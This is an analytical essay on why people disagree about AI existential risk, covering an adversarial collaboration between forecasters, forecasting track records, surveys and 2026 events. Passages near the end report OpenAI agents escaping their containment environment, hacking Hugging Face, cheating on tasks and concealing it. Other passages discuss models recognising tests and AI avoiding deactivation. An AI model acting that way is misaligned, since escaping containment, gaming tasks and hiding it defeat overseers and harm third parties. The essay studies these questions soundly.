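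Nobody found a crux like that. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question was the most useful for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

Take the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

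| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers find the abilities, they will be about 30.3 points apart, and otherwise 19.2. To weight the two outcomes, the organisers combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% by averaging the log-odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

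0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

which is 1 point less than before. The published figure is a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the gap. It is slightly larger apparently because the organisers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the percentage to the 22.7 points.

The best of the 250 ideas does so little because, by Yael's own estimates, the answer should on average leave her where she is now, at 22.9%. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than she does, and the calculation also uses his estimate. If they agreed on the probability of that result, the expected gap in percentage points wouldn't shrink at all. The institute similarly says in its summary that if a single question could do much to reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

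The 5% is an average over both outcomes, so it doesn't show how much an unlikely result could change people's estimates. If testers did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the other outcome, in which testers don't find these abilities by 2030 and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

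### Topics that wouldn't have moved anyone

Six of the questions wouldn't have changed the median estimate in either camp by any amount. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year to 2030, and another was whether AI systems would write review articles for good journals and hit apps on their own. People argue about such things all the time. For these 22 people, it seems, they could have argued about them for another eight weeks without getting anywhere on the main question. (The wording may have been partly to blame, since ten minutes isn't long to consider a question, and both groups took related questions more seriously when they were put differently.)

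Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimate at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they weren't convincing now, it was hard to see why it should matter if they changed their minds. Resolving the question would therefore be expected to move the two camps' estimates further apart. Like the political opponents Elga describes, the two camps didn't treat each other as peers.

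The groups also considered a longer-term question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The question was less useful as a crux than that gap suggests, because the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight less worried and four neither, and both camps were split. Some thought it would show that powerful AI was under control, and others thought it would show that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. In Acemoglu and colleagues' mathematical model, people can likewise draw different conclusions from an observation that nobody disputes.

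### Agreement over a thousand years

The gap narrowed considerably when the institute asked about longer periods and a wider range of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population, or making people's lives so bad that their average rating of them fell below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
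| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly.)

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned participants and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that machines would be slow to master the physical world, and that societies might decide not to deploy the AI they had built.

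So much of the dispute is about speed. Many of the sceptics were quite worried, and one wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. Another called both a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "too damn high" and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

This agreement is easy to overstate. The list of bad outcomes includes harm from people misusing AI, which many critics of alignment research already worry about. When the institute asked only about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%. Also, nobody has shown that they can forecast a thousand years ahead, and most of the evidence about superforecasters' accuracy comes from questions that resolve within two years.

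### Different starting points

The study's fourth and last hypothesis was that the two groups disagree about more than AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated.

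Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about what this showed. One suggested that the concerned camp has to rely on theory because it is predicting a break with the past and has no precedents to point to. Another replied that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade proven forecasters is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. He thought the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, while safety researchers have a personal stake in their work being important.

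The second reader has a point about incentives, and a researcher who has spent her career on AI risk should take it seriously. But he probably puts too much weight on the forecasters' record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

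### Objections to the study

Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed. The sceptics had already been through four months of discussion in 2022 and still put the risk of extinction below 1%, so anyone those arguments had persuaded was ineligible. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so the study is weak evidence of how machine learning researchers who doubt the danger would respond. The concerned participants came largely through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. They also spent less than half as many hours on the study as the sceptics.

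The organisers had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without arguing, so no one can say how much of the fall from 25% to 20% came from the discussion.

The crux results depend heavily on how the organisers worded the questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the study on LessWrong, one reader found several of the definitions confusing. A sceptic in the study objected that an AI could technically meet the conditions of the METR question with only very weak forms of the abilities. The organisers also didn't ask how people would respond if several of the events happened together. A sceptic who would barely change her mind after any one warning sign might change it considerably if they all appeared in the same year.

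The study's conditions were more favorable than those a researcher usually has when she answers a critic. Its participants were paid, had moderators, and shared the aim of finding out why they disagreed. Few critics will give her 80 hours, and she can't spend even 31 hours on each of many critics. The participants may still have needed more time or meetings in person, as the institute itself wonders.

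### People who are new to the arguments

All of this concerns people who had already made up their minds. Many others, including many AI experts, have never looked closely at the arguments for worrying about AI risk.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, like resources and not being shut down. He found that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental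 convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.)

Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that a lot of scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but his data support this only weakly. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. About a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety. They knew the terms better and worried much more than everyone else, which could produce a good part of the correlation. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. Only about 10% of those Field contacted responded, so the sample may be unusual in other ways too.

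Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't refute him, because five minutes of reading can't teach anyone a subject. The sceptics in the institute's study are a harder case for his view. They had read a good deal about AI risk, and some listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments for it, but their estimates stayed near 0.1%.

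A live event seems to have had more effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They chose from seven probability ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

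| How much they already knew | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, but 61% of people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by only about 6 points. Two of the experts (20%) gave a lower answer the second time.

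The pattern by familiarity is consistent with people mostly responding to arguments they haven't heard before. Those who already knew the case for worry had presumably allowed for it. The newcomers' estimates did not necessarily become more accurate. They answered immediately after listening to a skilled advocate for an hour, in a room where they knew what he hoped they would say. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and started out around 50%, far above the median of 5% in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The two authors were also the moderator and the speaker, though they acknowledge most of these limits.

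Still, an hour was enough to move more than half of those who knew a little about the subject, while the eight weeks of the adversarial collaboration hardly moved people who knew a lot. A researcher who wants to change minds will probably change more of them in the same time by addressing an audience that is new to the question than by debating a committed opponent. It is less clear whether she should want to, since critics can reach that audience first and may find it just as easy to move.

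### Values or predictions?

Political disputes often persist because people want different things. If the dispute over AI risk persisted for that reason, evidence would not settle it, and the two sides would do better to bargain.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims, and judgements of what is good or bad. They then used the models to compare optimists' arguments with pessimists', one pair at a time, and find contradictions. They counted a contradiction as a root if it would remain after the others had been resolved.

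The comparison on existential risk covered 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. In an average pair of opposing conclusions, causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots of the disagreement, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0%, and values only 11.1%, although guests talked about facts more than anything else.

For example, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, and he thinks many good AI systems would contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he thinks humanity won't get a second chance.

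Guests disagreed more about values in the debate about AI companions than in the debate about AI risk. For instance, they disagreed about whether comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a person. However, the sample was too small to be sure of the difference between the debates.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unspoken, so the models had to infer them. Most of the pairs never spoke to each other, and some of the contradictions might have disappeared if they had. The reasons people give on a podcast also may not be the ones that convinced them. Someone who loves building technology may find it easier to believe it can be controlled, and that would show up in this analysis as a causal disagreement. But the main result fits the adversarial collaboration, where both camps thought that even a small chance of catastrophe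 was worth worrying about.

Koçak and colleagues say that evidence can settle differences of belief, unlike differences of value. It can in principle, but the beliefs that matter most here are about how future AI systems will behave. The adversarial collaboration suggests that what people learn by 2030 may do little to settle them.

### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two teams have probably done more than anyone else to debate AI risk in public. *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" both came out in April 2025, and many readers took them as the two main alternatives. The writers debated each other over the following months. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team for the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on.

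The two teams agreed on more than most readers would have guessed. Both expected AI to be at least as important as the internet. They thought it would soon reach top scores on most existing tests but might still fail at everyday tasks. They considered alignment an unsolved problem and thought people shouldn't hand important decisions or critical systems over to AI. They wanted companies to be more open, and they wanted governments to understand the industry better and watch for any company secretly using AI to speed up its own AI research.

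Both sides' central agreement was that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly AI that can match people across nearly everything they do, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Each side could accept this without changing its position, because they still disagreed about how likely strong AGI was to arrive soon. The *AI 2027* team thought it could well come within a few years and lead quickly to something far more capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubted.

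Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle position many readers want is harder to reach than it looks, because each side has a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence support one another. For example, they don't accept that people have adopted generative AI unusually fast, which many on the other side regard as obvious. They also put less trust in numerical forecasts of the sort that *AI 2027* relies on. Averaging the two teams' dates wouldn't resolve whether AI can speed up its own development or whether the rest of the world sets the pace.

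Averaging dates won't produce a coherent view. But people can test some parts of a worldview separately, such as how quickly hospitals adopt a new tool or how much faster AI makes AI research. People who are unsure which worldview is correct can also plan for both, as the joint article's policy proposals more or less do.

The long arguments in both this exchange and the adversarial collaboration made it much clearer where people disagree. A researcher who understands those disagreements knows that she can leave economic growth figures out of her reply to a sceptic, and that a demonstration of dangerous behaviour would interest him more than another theoretical argument. She can also work with him on transparency rules while they still disagree. If he has already heard and rejected her case, she shouldn't expect another eight weeks of debate to bring his estimate close to hers.

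## What has changed minds about AI risk?

Eight weeks of organised argument did little to narrow the disagreement between worried forecasters and sceptics. Yet over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies all called for AI to advance more slowly. To judge how much argument changes minds, a researcher would need to know whether argument or events caused shifts like this one.

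Timing gives some evidence of whether events or arguments changed people's minds, since an incident can't change anyone's mind before it happens. A comparison group would help more. If two similar groups watched the same events and only one had heard the arguments, the arguments would probably explain any difference in how much their views changed. People's own accounts are weaker evidence, because people often misjudge what persuaded them.

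Changing someone's mind may also take an argument and an event together. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. She hears an argument that capable AI agents will break out of any restriction that keeps them from a goal. She finds it interesting but stays at 10%. A year later, some agents break out of a test environment. Because of the argument, she thinks this is three times as likely if people are going to lose control as if they aren't, so her estimate rises to 25% (from odds of 1:9 to 3:9). Her neighbour also started at 10% but never heard the argument. He takes the break-out for an ordinary software failure and stays at 10%.

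Anyone who polled her straight after the argument would have concluded that it had failed. If the neighbour is right about the break-out, the argument has also made her more likely to misread it.

### Forecasts that have come due

People who wrote down their expectations in advance are easier to judge. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 169 participants on them. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

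On AI, both groups had expected too little, and the superforecasters missed by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
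| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If you divide the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each of the four rows and multiply the ratios, the experts come out ahead by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

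AI experts in the tournament were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. This is a rough test, since many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, a sceptic who badly underestimated AI progress on mathematics tests has good reason to expect faster progress from now on, and much less reason to defer to worried people about extinction.

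Another group's AI forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who were mostly young AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do all human work would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for five tests of AI research skills were mostly right. However, they were forecasting only about a year ahead, compared with almost three years for the tournament's participants.

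### The expert panel in 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer, so we can see whose views had changed. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9.

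The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody had paired experts with superforecasters to persuade each other. Many individuals lowered their answers, and 11% of all participants did so by more than a whole level.

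The two groups had similar timelines. Both gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, though the two studies didn't have the same participants.

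In two waves of an expert survey, AI progress soon began to outpace the median forecast. When the later wave opened on 20 April, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took humans about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testers at METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that the median expert in the earlier wave expected AI to score 14% on a very hard programming test in 2026, and that results since that wave closed already made this look much too low.

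In the next wave, in May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Each figure comes from a single wave, so they don't show whether anyone had become more worried. They also can't be compared with the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022, because that was the chance of human extinction.

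They do show how little a big surprise about speed might change an estimate of catastrophe. Take one forecaster who holds both numbers and, to keep it simple, thinks progress will be either slow or rapid. If she raises her chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50%, her chance of catastrophe goes from

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert on its AI panel gave rapid progress a 23% chance by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question was actually about the percentage of panellists who would eventually describe progress as rapid. An expert could answer 23% because she expects about a quarter of her colleagues to call progress rapid too readily, while seeing no chance of rapid progress herself.

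People can come to expect a bigger impact from AI and still expect a good one. The superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance the most, and 69.8% of them thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, alignment researchers who both take the risk of catastrophe seriously, disagreed about how advanced AI would arrive. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely. In a long exchange in November 2021, they looked for a prediction they would disagree on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

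In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the conditions of an existing challenge. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for the challenge. When he saw that its rules required the AI to be open source, he restated this as more than 16% that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Although the wording differs slightly, Christiano treated both as forecasts of the same thing and took Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the question had resolved to yes.

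Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2.

Christiano calls this one bit of "epistemic credit". If no AI had won gold, he would have earned only about an eighth of a bit (a factor of 0.92 / 0.84 = 1.10), because both men thought that outcome was more likely.

In principle, someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally before their bet should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. One reader objected that a factor of 1.05 would be more sensible, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Each had given the contest only a few hours' thought, so their guesses are weak evidence of how reliable their broader worldviews are.

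The result is even weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the factor of two only compares two forecasters. What matters for catastrophe is how much likelier an early gold medal was in a world heading for disaster than in a world that isn't. If you think it was 12% likely in the first case and 10% in the second, your odds of catastrophe go up by a factor of 1.2, which takes a credence of 10% to 11.8%. Somebody who thinks fast progress is very dangerous would use a larger factor, but a sceptic would dispute that fast progress is so dangerous.

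Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a sudden take-off from 30% to 50%. He expected to learn little from the result about the nature of intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on AI for proving theorems. He also said he would change his estimates less if the AI won without solving the hardest problems. In 2025, the winning systems solved all but the last of the six problems.

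The bet is still a good model for other disputes, since both men committed to numbers and one of them conceded. But they couldn't find another clear-cut disagreement that would resolve in time. When the bet was settled, one reader who had followed the discussion wrote that he had lost track of which underlying views it was supposed to test.

### What moved people in 2026

Christiano has since become more alarmed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November he warned on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). By then AI had achieved much more than the medal, so nobody can say how much of his increased alarm came from the bet.

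Many people at AI companies were moving in the same direction, or at least speaking more openly. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June Anthropic asked for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. The company's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

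On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement had 1,171 signers at first and 1,386 in a later version, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the statement as a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

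Some signers said that AI progress had surprised them. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that it kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz, who had tested AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Someone could sign for that reason without having changed their mind, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people changed theirs.

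That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing part of its work on new models. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), a report from a conference of AI insiders, recounts that the leader of one AI laboratory said the incident had substantially increased his concern about losing control. This is very direct evidence that events can change minds, but it comes from one unnamed person.

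On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's public warning, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. He wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. Isaac (2026) notes in the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei had been warning about the dangers for years. The change was in his view of what to do about them. The Hugging Face incident may have contributed, but Anthropic had apparently asked for the option to slow down before it happened.

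Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed with him. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since none of them wants to slow down alone. If so, some of these executives may have privately favoured a slower pace for a long time, and spoken up once it looked as if the others would too. Four rivals agreeing within a day suggests that they were influencing each other, not that each had independently examined the evidence that weekend.

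Social influence is also a problem in surveys of safety specialists. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained about an "echo chamber" in which organisers invite people partly for their views, give them memos by the most central figures to read, and then poll them. Answers collected this way aren't independent of each other.

### Two researchers who changed their minds

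The most informative account by someone who changed his mind is *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field. He had expected language models to develop as earlier approaches to AI had, seeming mysterious at first and then becoming useful, limited and harmless tools. He still thinks critics are right that the models need enormous amounts of data, learn only superficially after training, and may do better on tests than in unfamiliar situations.

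He no longer finds any of this reassuring, because a system can have all these weaknesses and still keep getting better at steering the world. He also fears that models now recognise tests so well that future experiments will reveal almost nothing about how they would behave if nobody could control them. The models' progress prompted him to think again, but he changed his mind because he stopped treating their limitations as a reason to expect safety.

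Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI might match people. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be a few years or decades away. ChatGPT had come out the previous November. The arguments for danger were much older, and Bengio has since said he should have paid attention to them sooner. His case looks a lot like that of the woman with the 10% credence, who needed an event before an old argument had any effect.

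These two men are not a random sample, because people who change their minds in a striking way are more likely to write about it than people who saw the same events and kept their views.

### Has the wider field moved?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This looks like a large change from March, when *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reported that only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry.

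But the two surveys measured different things. Someone can worry most about misinformation and still want the most advanced AI to slow down. Question wording matters too. The research group AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment in its 2023 survey, which had the median of 5%. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys build the existential framing into their questions. A person might well answer 5% when asked about extinction but never mention it unprompted.

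Measuring how the summer's events changed minds would require asking the same people the same question before and after. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), provides the "before" measurement. IST surveyed national security leaders before the recent loss-of-control incidents and found that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to keep the American lead in AI. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure the incidents would have influenced the results. Repeating the survey could test this, although respondents will also have heard many new arguments in the meantime.

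### People who weren't moved

Some critics saw the same events and kept their views. After Coxon's television appearance, Gary Marcus was still arguing that AI won't kill everyone. A swarm of agents breaking into a company fits his view of AI's present harms as well as it fits Yudkowsky's fears, so he isn't simply ignoring the evidence.

Others object to slowing down AI development, whatever the risk. The Trump administration's answer in September was "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The administration had been exposed to arguments about AI risk, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. The Chinese response was to call the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. People who reason like this might not change their position even if they came to think catastrophe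 was much more likely, because they are mainly thinking about what their rivals would do.

It can also be reasonable not to become more worried just because AI has improved faster than expected. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks that recent progress has made recursive self-improvement, once an abstract and futuristic idea, plausible. He also argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. If he's right, people have learned a lot in the last year about whether the dangerous situation will arise, but much less about what will happen if it does.

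### Where the best crux stands now

The adversarial collaboration's best crux was whether testers such as METR would find by the end of 2030 that AI can survive on its own in the wild. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, have now written a post-mortem of a real escape, the Hugging Face incident. According to Martin, the agents organised themselves, broke out to cheat on their tasks, and concealed what they were doing.

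The agents' break-in at a company to cheat on a task is alarming, but it doesn't meet the conditions, which require agents to pay for their own computers and survive attempts to switch them off. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in September about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks, but Axios presents this as a possibility. The question remains open, with four years left.

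The organisers asked how people would respond to a yes or a no, and the incident falls between the two. The organisers could learn more by asking the same 22 people what they think of it.

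## How much should a critic's fame count?

The people arguing about AI risk differ widely in fame. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize and appears on television, while the physicist who found the bug in the *AI 2027* model writes under a pseudonym. A prominence asymmetry is a large difference in fame or audience between the two sides of a dispute. A famous critic may attack little-known researchers, or an unknown critic may find a mistake in a famous laboratory's work.

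Fame sometimes shows that a person has good judgement. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun became famous because they kept working on neural networks when most of their field had little hope for the approach, and they turned out to be right. They could have been wrong, so their record gives people a reason to listen to them about neural networks. But a critic can also become famous through a bestselling book, a talent for television or a post that happened to spread. These bring a larger audience but don't make the critic's next argument more likely to be correct.

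Even a good record should matter less once you have checked the argument. Suppose 30% of the objections that a researcher hears from critics with good records are correct, compared with 10% of those from unknown critics. Her way of checking objections passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones. If an objection passes, the chance that it is correct is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79% for a critic with a good record, and

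0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50% for an unknown one.

If the researcher's check were right 99% of the time, the figures would be 98% and 92%. A critic's record is therefore most useful when the researcher is deciding what to read or can't check the argument herself, and it hardly matters for a bug in the code.

### One paper under three names

In practice, people give an author's name a lot of weight even when they have the whole work in front of them. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this with a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

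| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

These 313 reviewers had all accepted an invitation that named no author, so the differences don't come from who agreed to take part. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better, although the data were the same.

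Other researchers received an invitation that named an author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review Smith's paper and 28.5% agreed to review Inoua's. The people who knowingly agreed to review Inoua's paper were more lenient than the others. His disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant, but Smith kept his advantage.

This was one paper at one journal, and few critics are as eminent as Smith. Reviewers can't check everything in a paper, and Smith's record is some evidence about the parts they can't check, so some of their generosity may have been reasonable. But that can hardly justify a gap of 43 percentage points when their job was to assess the paper itself.

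An institution's name may matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence of bias. Neither experiment involved AI companies, though, and a leading AI company may impress people more than a good university does.

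A famous laboratory can study its own models in ways that an unknown critic can't, so it deserves some trust about what those models did. But it has no special authority over the statistics in its published papers, which outsiders can check, and it has a commercial interest in how people read the results.

### Who gets the coverage

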